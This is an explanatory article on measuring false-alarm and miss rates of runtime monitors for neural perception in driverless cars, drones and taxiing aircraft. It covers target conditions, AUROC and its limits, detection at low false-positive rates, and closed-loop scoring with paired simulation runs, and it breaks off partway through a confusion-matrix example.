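# False-Alarm and Miss Rates of Runtime Monitors for Learned Perception in Closed-Loop Operation

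## What is a perception monitor, and what counts as a false alarm or a miss?

A perception monitor runs alongside a machine's learned perception system and checks during operation whether an assumption behind the machine's safety still holds. Driverless cars, drones and some experimental aircraft use neural networks to turn camera images into the quantities they steer by, such as lane position or distance to an obstacle. These networks tend to be accurate on images like those in their training data but can fail badly on others. A typical monitor continually computes a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm triggers a simpler, safer fallback action, such as braking to a stop, going around or handing control to a person.

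A monitor's target condition is the condition it is scored on detecting. A false alarm is an alarm raised when that condition is absent, and a miss is a failure to raise an alarm in time to help when it is present. Researchers use several different target conditions, often under the same name.

This kind of monitoring predates deep learning. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), traces it back to programs that predicted when software for estimating human poses had failed. The survey also describes the basic difficulty that a robot at work has no correct answers to compare its network's outputs with. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, and people can count its errors only where a simulator, a reference instrument or later labelling provides the correct answers.

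### The loop, and where the assumption enters

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous machine as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software turns the recordings into usable concepts, planning software picks a course, and low-level controllers carry it out. In closed-loop operation, the perception output and any alarm change what the machine does, including where it moves, and so change what its sensors record next.

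An aircraft taxiing down a runway by camera is a simple case. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, simulate a small Cessna with a camera on its right wing. A network turns each image into two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. The controller sets the rate of turn from those two numbers alone:

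turn rate = tan(−0.74 × estimated distance − 0.44 × estimated heading error)

This formula does not include the true position. If the network places the aircraft a metre to the right of where it is, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft ends up a metre to the left of the line.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, specify what a safety argument needs for a similar aircraft. The aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. The argument assumes that the distance estimate is off by at most 1.3 metres and the heading estimate by at most 7 degrees. They chose these figures during an experiment on calibrating alarms. The fallback is to brake to a stop, which doesn't require a camera. Their network's training images all showed clear mornings. In one set of 20 simulated runs without a fallback,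 rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates degraded at once, and every aircraft left the runway.

Applying Sinha and colleagues' error limits to Gupta and colleagues' controller gives a rough idea of what the limits do. If both errors are at their limits and push the aircraft the same way, it settles where the controller's two terms cancel, at 1.3 + (0.44 × 7) / 0.74, or about 5.5 metres from the centreline. That is half a metre inside the runway's edge. If the distance error grows from 1.3 to 2 metres, the aircraft settles at about 6.2 metres, which is off the runway.

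Sinha and colleagues use a different controller and a more careful version of the same reasoning. At each step, their software works out every position the aircraft could occupy, given the estimate and the allowed error, and accepts a manoeuvre only if a safe braking plan exists from all of them. They prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if the error stays within the bound at every step before the alarm. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm no later than the first step at which the error exceeds the bound. Choosing a looser bound triggers the fallback less often but forces more cautious driving in good conditions.

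The general pattern appears in Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, as an implication:

(the guarantee holds in the model) and (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the guarantee holds for the real machine)

When the assumption fails, the proof no longer covers the machine, but the machine may still be safe. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that those about sensing and perception were often underspecified. A monitor can check a specific bound such as "within 1.3 metres" much more easily than a vague assumption such as "perception is reliable".

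### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address and tests them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

Some monitors check whether current conditions fall within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. They often use instruments other than the camera. Dario and colleagues' version assumes that satellite and inertial readings of the aircraft's position and attitude are available, and tests whether these fall inside a cone of permitted approaches. For the taxiing aircraft, a rule might require daylight and a dry runway. Engineers can read and verify such rules, which helps in certification. But the network can also fail when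 conditions are within the ODD, and the monitor then raises no alarm.

Other monitors flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data on which the network was trained. Dario and colleagues measure four simple properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and reject the image if any of them is extremely high or low compared with the training set. Sinha and colleagues use an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and rebuilds images and does so poorly for new kinds of image. Some inputs are less unfamiliar than others. Rain or dusk causes a near-distribution shift, which changes how the scene looks to the sensor but not its content, as a cow on the runway would. Hodge and colleagues describe the broader statistical idea of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct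 label does not. They list night driving, fog and a blurred camera among the causes.

The remaining group looks for signs of model error in the network's internal activations, its confidence, or the consistency of its outputs over time. If the estimate jumps from half a metre left of the centreline to four metres right between two consecutive frames, something has gone wrong, even if the image looks ordinary. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring. Other papers use the term differently. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses it for inputs on which the network is wrong, as a way of scoring monitors rather than building them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to images for which a network's internal features contain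 too little of the runway.

These categories only partly overlap. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but barely appears in the training data, and the network may have failed to learn even a sign that appears often. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images against the ODD they had written for the landing task, and only about 64% fell inside it.

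### The two-by-two table

Once someone has fixed the target condition, every case falls into one of four cells:

| | Target condition present | Target condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | True positive (TP) | False alarm, or false positive (FP) |
| No alarm, or too late | Miss, or false negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts:

- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
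- miss rate = FN / (FN + TP)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose an aircraft makes 1,000 taxi runs and the error bound fails in 20 of them. The monitor raises a timely alarm in 18 of those 20, and also in 49 of the 980 runs where the bound holds. Its miss rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Its precision is 18 out of 67, or about 27%, so about 73% of its alarms are false. People use "false-alarm rate" for both the 5% and the 73%, so readers have to check which denominator a paper uses.

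### One alarm, four verdicts

The table does not define "present", so that definition must be chosen first. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is in light rain, and the training images contained no rain, so the input has shifted. The aircraft is 0.5 metres left of the centreline, but the network estimates 0.9 metres, an error of 0.4 metres. Its heading estimate is off by 2 degrees. The network's developers count any distance error above 0.5 metres, or any heading error above 3 degrees, as a perception error. The monitor raises an alarm and the aircraft brakes, although without the alarm it would have taxied to the end without trouble.

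| Target condition | Present in this case? | Verdict on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted input | Yes, no rain in the training images | Correct |
| Perception error | No, both errors within the developers' tolerance | False alarm |
| Violated assumption | No, within 1.3 metres and 7 degrees | False alarm |
| Coming hazard | No, the aircraft stays on the runway | False alarm |

If the monitor had raised no alarm in this rain, every verdict would be reversed, with a miss under the first target and no error under the other three. Small changes to the case can change the verdict under one target without changing it under another. With a distance error of 1 metre, there is a real perception error, but the safety assumption still holds. If the safety argument also assumed a dry runway, because wet tyres lengthen the braking distance, the rain would break that assumption even if the distance estimate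 were perfect. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, stress that proofs of this type rest on assumptions about the dynamics and the environment as well as perception.

Experiments show that detecting unfamiliar images and detecting a network's mistakes also differ in practice. Guérin and colleagues brightened the photographs in a standard image-classification test. The network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at one level of brightening and 38% at a stronger one, with no obvious point at which the images became unfamiliar. At the weaker level, a monitor that rejected every brightened picture would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. They also used the known labels to simulate a flawless detector of unfamiliar images, and scored it on whether it caught the network's mistakes. Even where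 the unfamiliar images showed wholly new kinds of object, the median share of mistakes it caught was below 93%. It missed the errors on familiar images, which such a detector accepts by design.

Likewise, the size of a perception error does not reliably show whether it is hazardous. Gupta and colleagues label an image as hazardous if the aircraft, starting from where the camera took it, would leave the runway within eight seconds under the given controller. They compared these labels with ones based on the size of the network's error. In some positions the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a large error, and in others it left the runway despite a small one. Changing the error threshold did not remove the mismatch, because the effect of an error in closed loop also depends on where the aircraft is, which way the error pushes it and what the network outputs over the following seconds.

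Hazards are the most important target to score a monitor against, but they are also the hardest to label, because someone has to establish what would have happened without the alarm, and the labels change whenever the controller does. Shifted inputs are easy to label in a test set but are the least informative about safety. A violation of the assumption behind a safety proof falls between the two. It has a definite value at each moment and bears directly on the proof, but some of the alarms it triggers prevent nothing. Sinha and colleagues report that their monitor occasionally stopped an aircraft that would have stayed on the runway. For a system with a safety argument like theirs, this target seems the most natural, as long as readers don't mistake its false-alarm rate for the rate of needless stops.

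### Why a late alarm is a miss

An alarm is useful only if it leaves the fallback enough time to avert the hazard. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second and has veered 20 degrees away from the centreline. If it brakes in a straight line at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts 4.3 metres sideways on the way. To stay within the 6-metre limit, it must start braking before it is 1.7 metres from the centreline. With brakes twice as strong, it could wait until about 3.9 metres. The lead time is the time between an alarm and the last moment at which the hazard can be averted. An alarm with no lead time counts as a miss, just as if the monitor had raised no alarm.

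The deadline therefore depends on both the monitor and the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this for simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each run at short intervals and tried different responses from the saved points, looking for the last point at which the task still had, on a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. Of 66 failed runs in one setting, 14 contained such a point if the robot simply carried on. When a scripted recovery move was also available, the number rose to 34. In the other 32 runs, no point they tested reached that threshold with either response, though a smaller chance of rescue may have remained. The figures do not carry over to vehicles, but the deadline there also depends on the available response.

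For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify the response and its deadline, as well as the assumption, signal and threshold, for each condition they monitor. Sinha and colleagues avoid calculating a separate deadline by counting a miss whenever no alarm has come by the first step at which the error exceeds its bound. This rule is strict, since an alarm one step later may still leave ample room to brake, but it matches their proof, which covers the aircraft only up to that step.

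## What does AUROC on a held-out dataset show?

Researchers usually test a monitor first on a held-out dataset, a stored set of recordings kept out of training. Each recording is labeled positive if it contains the target condition and negative if it doesn't. The monitor scores each recording, but no machine acts on the score. Researchers usually summarize the results with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed the metrics for detecting out-of-distribution images and found no paper that omitted the AUROC.

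### From scores to a curve

Suppose the monitor on the taxiing aircraft scores nine images. In four of them the network's distance error exceeds 1.3 metres, which violates the safety assumption. These violations score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The assumption holds in the other five images, which score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. To draw the curve, start with a threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm, then lower it past one score at a time:

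| Alarm at or above | Violations detected (true-positive rate) | Normal images with an alarm (false-positive rate) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It rises by a quarter whenever the threshold passes a violation and moves right by a fifth whenever it passes a normal image. The area under it consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

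Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 20 ways to pair a violation with a normal image, and the violation has the higher score in 16 of them. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image, with ties counting as half. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Papers often report two other figures alongside AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) plots precision against recall (the true-positive rate). A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each violation's score. Here that is the average of 100%, 100%, 75% and 57%, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUPRC of roughly the share of positives in the dataset, here 0.44, so how good a given AUPRC is depends on that share.

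FPR95 is the false-positive rate when the threshold is lowered until the monitor detects 95% of the positives. With only four violations, the monitor has to detect all of them, which gives an FPR95 of 60%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that papers differ in which class they treat as positive. If a paper treats normal images as the positives, its FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning the share of unfamiliar images the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones.

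### What the area leaves out

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a machine in operation uses only one. On a larger test with 100 violations and 10,000 normal images, two very different detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.95. A patchy detector scores 90 of the violations above every normal image, while the scores of the other 10 are spread evenly among those of the normal images. A glare-prone detector scores all the violations above 9,500 of the normal images, but gives its highest scores to the 500 normal images with low sun in the lens.

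| | Patchy detector | Glare-prone detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Violations detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Violations detected at a 5% false-positive rate | 91 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| FPR95 | 45% | 5% |
| AUPRC | 0.90 | 0.09 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the glare-prone detector is useless because all ten of the alarms it is allowed go to sunny images. Yet its FPR95 is much better than the other detector's. A 0.1% limit is not especially strict for a monitor that scores every frame, since at ten images a second it allows a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

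More generally, a detector can have an AUROC of 0.999 even if it detects nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 0.1%. AUROC alone therefore guarantees some detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate only if it is above 0.999, and at a 1% rate only if it is above 0.99.

Even with a sensible threshold, a detector's miss rate can vary widely from one kind of unfamiliar input to another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that uses a network's confidence, on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. With one threshold, set so that 5% of familiar photographs triggered an alarm, ODIN missed 4% of the images in one unfamiliar set, 11% in another and 51% in a set of house numbers, although its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90. Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each unfamiliar set, which an operator can't do without knowing which unfamiliar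 inputs the machine will receive.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the positives are. If the nine-image dataset held ten copies of each normal image, the AUROC would stay at 0.80 while the AUPRC fell from 0.83 to 0.59. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that readers of an ROC curve easily misjudge a classifier's reliability when negatives far outnumber positives. AUROC doesn't depend on how serious each kind of error is either. Half the width of the curve covers false-positive rates above 50%, at which the aircraft would brake for most normal images.

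AUROC also doesn't measure how soon a detector raises an alarm after a fault begins. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft landing, with nine kinds of fault that began a third of the way through each 500-step run. The detector with the best AUROC, 0.874, predicts the craft's next state and scores the error in that prediction. Its first alarm came on average 272 steps after the fault began, with runs without an alarm counted as the maximum of 334. A detector that tracks simple statistics over a sliding window had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but its first alarm came after 49 steps on average. Much of the difference came from the thresholds. Mittag and colleagues set the slower detector's threshold at the highest score it gave to held-out normal data. A lower threshold would have produced earlier alarms but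 also more false ones.

The same experiment shows that a detector can get a high AUROC by responding to something other than faults. One detector measures how quickly similar stretches of a run diverge. Its AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared the steps after each fault with the steps before it. But its scores also rose during fault-free runs, enough to separate late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. When the researchers compared faulty and fault-free runs at the same step, its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance.

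The mix of driving conditions can have a similar effect. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors that predict when a driving planner will choose a different heading from an expert driver. Such disagreements are rare on straight roads and common in turns. The driving command alone, with no information about the plan's quality, gave an AUROC of 0.795. For example, suppose the planner disagrees with the expert in 2% of 1,000 straight-road frames and 40% of 1,000 turning frames. A monitor that outputs 1 in every turn and 0 everywhere else has an AUROC of 0.79, although it gives good and bad turns the same score. Reporting AUROC separately for turns and straight roads would reveal this, since both figures would be 0.5.

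### Detection at a low false-positive rate

Some recent studies report detection at a fixed, low false-positive rate as well as AUROC. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the tracks of surrounding objects that a driverless car's perception system produces. JEPA, or joint embedding predictive architecture, is a training method that hides parts of each track and trains a network to predict its own internal representation of the hidden parts. A standard outlier detector then scores how unusual a new track's representation is. The tracks came from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving scenes. The team created anomalies by copying normal test tracks and adding about 5 metres per second to a single speed reading in each copy. These altered copies made up half the test set.

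The AUROC was 0.877. At a 1% false-positive rate the monitor found 23.4% of the anomalies, and at 5% it found 52.9%. To find 95% of them, it would have had to flag 52.8% of the normal tracks. The learned representations helped a great deal, since the same outlier detector working on the raw tracks found only 1% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate, which is what chance would give.

Whether detecting 23.4% of anomalies is good enough depends on what the alarms are for. Fertig and colleagues intend their monitor to collect unusual cases for engineers to study later, and it triggers no fallback. Finding about a quarter of the anomalies with few false alarms is useful for that purpose, and they reasonably conclude that the monitor works within a strict false-alarm limit. The same monitor would be a poor trigger for an emergency stop, since it would miss about three anomalies in four. Its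 alarms would also be much less reliable on real roads than in the test set, where half the tracks are anomalous.

RAPT, a monitor for humanoid robots, performs better at an even lower false-positive rate, though on a different task. It reads the robot's joint and body sensors instead of camera images, 50 times a second. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (*RAPT*, 2026) trained it on simulated normal movement to predict each sensor reading and how much it usually varies. It raises an alarm if any one reading is far less likely than expected, or if the readings are unlikely on average. The team tested it in simulation on walking, throwing and two dances, with 15 kinds of fault. They counted each normal episode with any alarm as one false positive, and compared the monitors at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

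| Monitor | Average AUROC | Faults detected at 0.5% false positives per episode, range over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 0.92 | 67–75% |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.77 | 30–44% |
| PatchAD | 0.73 | 14–17% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.67 | 29–41% |

PatchAD has a higher AUROC than Deep SVDD but detects at most about half as many faults at the low false-alarm rate. A team choosing by AUROC would pick the worse monitor for this purpose. Munn and colleagues suggest that the older methods give some normal runs scores as extreme as those of faulty runs, which would lower AUROC only slightly but greatly reduce the number of faults detected when false alarms must be very rare.

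On a real robot, RAPT combined with a simple check for out-of-range readings detected 56 of 63 anomalous runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. These trials provide little evidence about whether it meets the 0.5% false-alarm target on hardware, because a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate, ten times the target, would raise no false alarms in 15 normal runs 46% of the time.

A detection rate such as "23.4% at 1%" can also be too high because of how researchers choose the threshold. Fertig and colleagues read their detection rates off the curve for the test data, which amounts to choosing the threshold after seeing the results. *EvoEye* (2026), which describes a monitor for Baidu's Apollo driving software, uses a more realistic procedure. It sets thresholds on a separate validation set to target false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and it also reports AUROC and AUPRC. The false-positive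 rate on new data can then differ from the target, as it would in operation.

### A perfect score against the wrong target

A high AUROC can also mislead because of what the labels record. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers detect unfamiliar images as a stand-in for detecting a network's mistakes, and that very good scores on the first task can give a false impression of safety. They tested two network designs on three collections of small photographs, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new kinds of object, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the originals, and three with adversarial attacks, which are subtle changes designed to make a network fail. This gave 54 scenarios.

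The simulated perfect detector of unfamiliar images had an AUROC of exactly 1 in all 54 cases, but it missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in most of them. It did worse on altered images and attacks than on new kinds of object.

The 7% figure depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network makes 600 mistakes on 10,000 familiar images and is always wrong on new kinds of object. If the test also contains 10,000 images of new objects, the flawless detector misses 600 of 10,600 mistakes, or 6%. If it contains only 100 such images, the detector misses 600 of 700, or 86%. Unfamiliar inputs may well be rare in ordinary operation, so such a detector could miss far more than 7% of mistakes there.

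Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the same 54 scenarios, and the rankings changed with what the monitors had to detect. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which rejects an image when the network's internal activations fall outside the ranges seen in training, was clearly the best at catching the network's mistakes but didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. The comparison favored the other five monitors, because each received the threshold that best balanced its precision and recall. Outside-the-Box's average share of mistakes caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision, when its ranges were set without the training images that the network gets wrong.

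Later work largely supports the distinction. Dario and colleagues adopt it for their runway monitors and describe OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many OOD detection methods are unsound even for finding unfamiliar inputs. A network can be uncertain about an ambiguous image of a familiar kind and confident about an image of an unfamiliar kind, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to unfamiliarity. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

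A team can still use AUROC by counting the network's mistakes as the positives. Guérin and colleagues point out that most of the public datasets already contain the labels needed to do this.

### When AUROC is the right measure

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, defend AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows how the models will be used. They reject the common belief that AUPRC is better whenever positives are rare, which they found repeated in 424 papers, 167 of them without a citation. But they accept that a full precision-recall curve can help show how a model would behave in use, which is close to Saito and Rehmsmeier's point.

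Their main argument is that AUROC gives equal weight to each wrongly ordered pair of neighbours, while AUPRC gives more weight to pairs with higher scores. The nine-image example has two such pairs. A normal image at 0.7 sits just above a violation at 0.6, and a normal image at 0.4 sits just above a violation at 0.3. Correcting either pair raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. Correcting the higher-scoring pair raises the AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.89, but correcting the lower-scoring pair raises it only to 0.85. Without a threshold or knowledge of how harmful each kind of error is, there is no reason to value one correction above the other, so AUROC is the more neutral choice.

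AUROC on a held-out dataset is suited to the early development of a monitor, when a team is comparing possible scores and has not yet chosen a threshold or a fallback. The labels must match the target condition, and the team should compare results on the same kind of case, for example turns with turns. If one candidate's ROC curve is higher than another's at every false-positive rate, the first candidate is better at any threshold and has a higher AUROC. If the curves cross, as those of PatchAD and Deep SVDD probably do, the better choice depends on the false-positive rate the operation can tolerate.

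McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC when misses do far more harm than false alarms, as in cancer screening. They reason that doctors will then set a low threshold, so mistakes among the low scores matter most. This reasoning applies poorly to a monitor that triggers a fallback. A missed hazard may do far more harm than a needless stop, but the monitor scores thousands of normal images for every hazard, so a low threshold would keep stopping the machine. The threshold therefore has to be high, and mistakes among the highest scores matter most. Once a team knows roughly how many false alarms it can accept, the detection rate at that level is a better basis for choosing a monitor than AUROC.

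## How is a monitor scored once its alarms change what the vehicle does?

A stored dataset contains sensor data recorded while no alarm was changing what the machine did. Suppose a new monitor is tested on a 60-second camera recording of the taxiing aircraft and raises an alarm at second 20. In operation, the aircraft would have braked and soon stopped, but in the recording it keeps rolling for another 40 seconds, through positions it would never have reached. Any hits, misses or false alarms counted in those 40 seconds therefore come from a run that would not have happened with the monitor in operation.

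### Running each scenario twice

The recording is still valid up to the first alarm, because until then the monitor has changed nothing. A tester can use it to check whether that alarm came before the hazard, but not to find out whether the fallback would have worked or what drawbacks it would have had. To learn that, the tester has to run the same scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with the alarms connected to the fallback and once without. A simulator can repeat the weather, the traffic and the sensor noise, which is rarely possible on a real road.

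Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes:

| Without the monitor | With the monitor | Effect of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | No accident | Prevented the accident |
| Accident | Accident | Missed it, or raised the alarm too late |
| No accident | No accident | None, or a needless fallback |
| No accident | Accident | Caused the accident through the fallback |

A test on stored data can't reveal accidents that the monitor causes. Suppose that in 100 pairs of runs, each with and without the monitor, it prevents eight accidents and causes three. The net benefit is five fewer accidents, but a count of detected hazards would leave out the three it caused. Testers need many pairs because the results of a single pair can also differ by luck, since other road users may behave differently once the vehicle's path changes.

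### Three scores from two returns

The team that simulated a flawless detector of unfamiliar images also proposed a general way to score such comparisons. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give every moment of a run a safety reward and a mission reward. For a car, the safety reward might be −1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and the mission reward 1 while the car is moving and 0 while it stands still. Adding up the rewards from one moment to the end of the episode gives the safety return and the mission return. Three scores follow:

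- safety gain = average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return without it)
- residual hazard = average of (safety return with perfect perception − safety return with the monitor)
- availability cost = average of (mission return without the monitor − mission return with it)

The averages cover the whole operational design domain, with common conditions counting for more than rare ones. Strictly, measuring residual hazard requires a third run, in which the simulator gives the controller the correct values instead of the network's estimates. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. That total doesn't depend on the monitor, so readers can use it to check published results.

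Few teams can compute these returns for every situation a vehicle might meet, so Guerin and colleagues allow approximations on a labeled dataset. The simplest one treats every network error as equally harmful. The safety return is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Each image then adds to at most one score:

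| Network | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Alarm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | No alarm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Alarm | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | No alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over all the images gives the familiar rates, scaled by how often the network is wrong:

- safety gain = error rate × detection rate
- residual hazard = error rate × miss rate
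- availability cost = (1 − error rate) × false-positive rate

In the earlier example of 1,000 taxi runs, with 18 detections, two misses and 49 false alarms, the safety gain is 0.018, the residual hazard 0.002 and the availability cost 0.049.

The scaling can hide that a monitor is useless. Guerin and colleagues changed the brightness of photographs of everyday objects and animals, then tested two monitors on them. One monitor used the classifying network's internal features, and the other used those of a separate autoencoder.

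| Features used | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier's own | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

The first two scores add up to about 0.325 in both rows, which is the network's error rate. Dividing by that rate shows that the autoencoder monitor detected 57% of the mistakes and rejected 45% of the correct answers. The other monitor detected 23% of the mistakes and rejected the same share of correct answers, so it did no better than random alarms. Its availability cost was lower only because it raised fewer alarms. The autoencoder monitor also had a much higher safety gain when the team scored both monitors on detecting the altered images themselves.

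Equal weighting is also unrealistic for most vehicles. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a 30 speed-limit sign for a 20 is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30.

### Pedestrian braking in a simulator

Guerin and colleagues scored one monitor both ways in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A network checks the camera images for pedestrians, and the car brakes if the network detects one in a danger zone ahead. The monitor raises an alarm if the image contrast falls too low or detections are inconsistent from one frame to the next. Any alarm stops the car. The team ran 53 simulations of 220 steps each, disturbing the images in twelve ways, including smoke, rain and sun flare.

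| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first row describes a fairly good monitor. The detector was wrong in about 25% of frames, and the monitor caught 76% of those errors while flagging 9% of the good frames. In the second row, about eight of the 53 runs (15%) had an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, and the car lost an average of about 176 of its 220 steps of driving.

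Much of that loss arises because the test ends the episode at the first stop, so the car earns no further mission reward even if the alarm was false and the road is clear. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame, independently of the others. Over 220 frames, it would stop the car in 89% of hazard-free runs and remove about 60% of the driving time. If the car could move off again after ten frames, the same monitor would remove only about 9% of the driving time. The figure of 0.800 is therefore best read as the loss from this monitor when every stop is permanent. The loss could be far smaller with a fallback that let the car resume.

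The team also assumed that the car stops instantly, from one frame to the next. This slightly raises the availability cost, because the car loses driving time at once, but it also improves the monitor's safety score. A real car moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 6 metres to stop, so some alarms that prevented an accident in the simulator might come too late on a road.

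Paired runs also count lucky stops as safety gains. If smoke triggers an alarm long before the pedestrian appears, the car has already stopped and can't hit the pedestrian, so the run counts towards the safety gain. A safety gain means little without the matching availability cost, because a monitor that stopped the car at the first step would have had a safety gain of 0.15, no residual hazard and an even higher availability cost.

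### When a false alarm reduces safety

In the simplified scores, a false alarm reduces only availability, but Guerin and colleagues' drone test shows how it can also reduce safety. When a drone over a city loses track of its position, a network labels each part of a camera image as a category such as road, building or tree. It then proposes circular landing sites that avoid roads and buildings. The monitor re-examines each site at full resolution and rejects any where it detects a road or building. If no site remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

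The test used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each, 420 in all. Scored on unsafe sites, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. These add up to 1, which suggests they are shares of the unsafe sites and that the monitor rejected about 80% of them. When the team then scored the safety of the place where the drone came down, the safety gain fell to 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

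The difference arises because the first method ignores wrongly rejected sites. If the drone's only safe site is a patch of grass and the monitor rejects it, the parachute may bring the drone down on a road, and the safety gain for that image is negative. The team didn't calculate an availability cost, because the drone has already abandoned its mission by then. The same reasoning applies to any machine whose fallback is risky, such as a car that stops in a fast lane.

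### Failure probabilities from a confusion matrix

A team can also estimate closed-loop results without simulating any images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a network called TaxiNet. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers divided its position into five bands and its heading into three, then counted how often the network put each of 11,108 images into the right band. The result is a confusion matrix, shown here for the heading:

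| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

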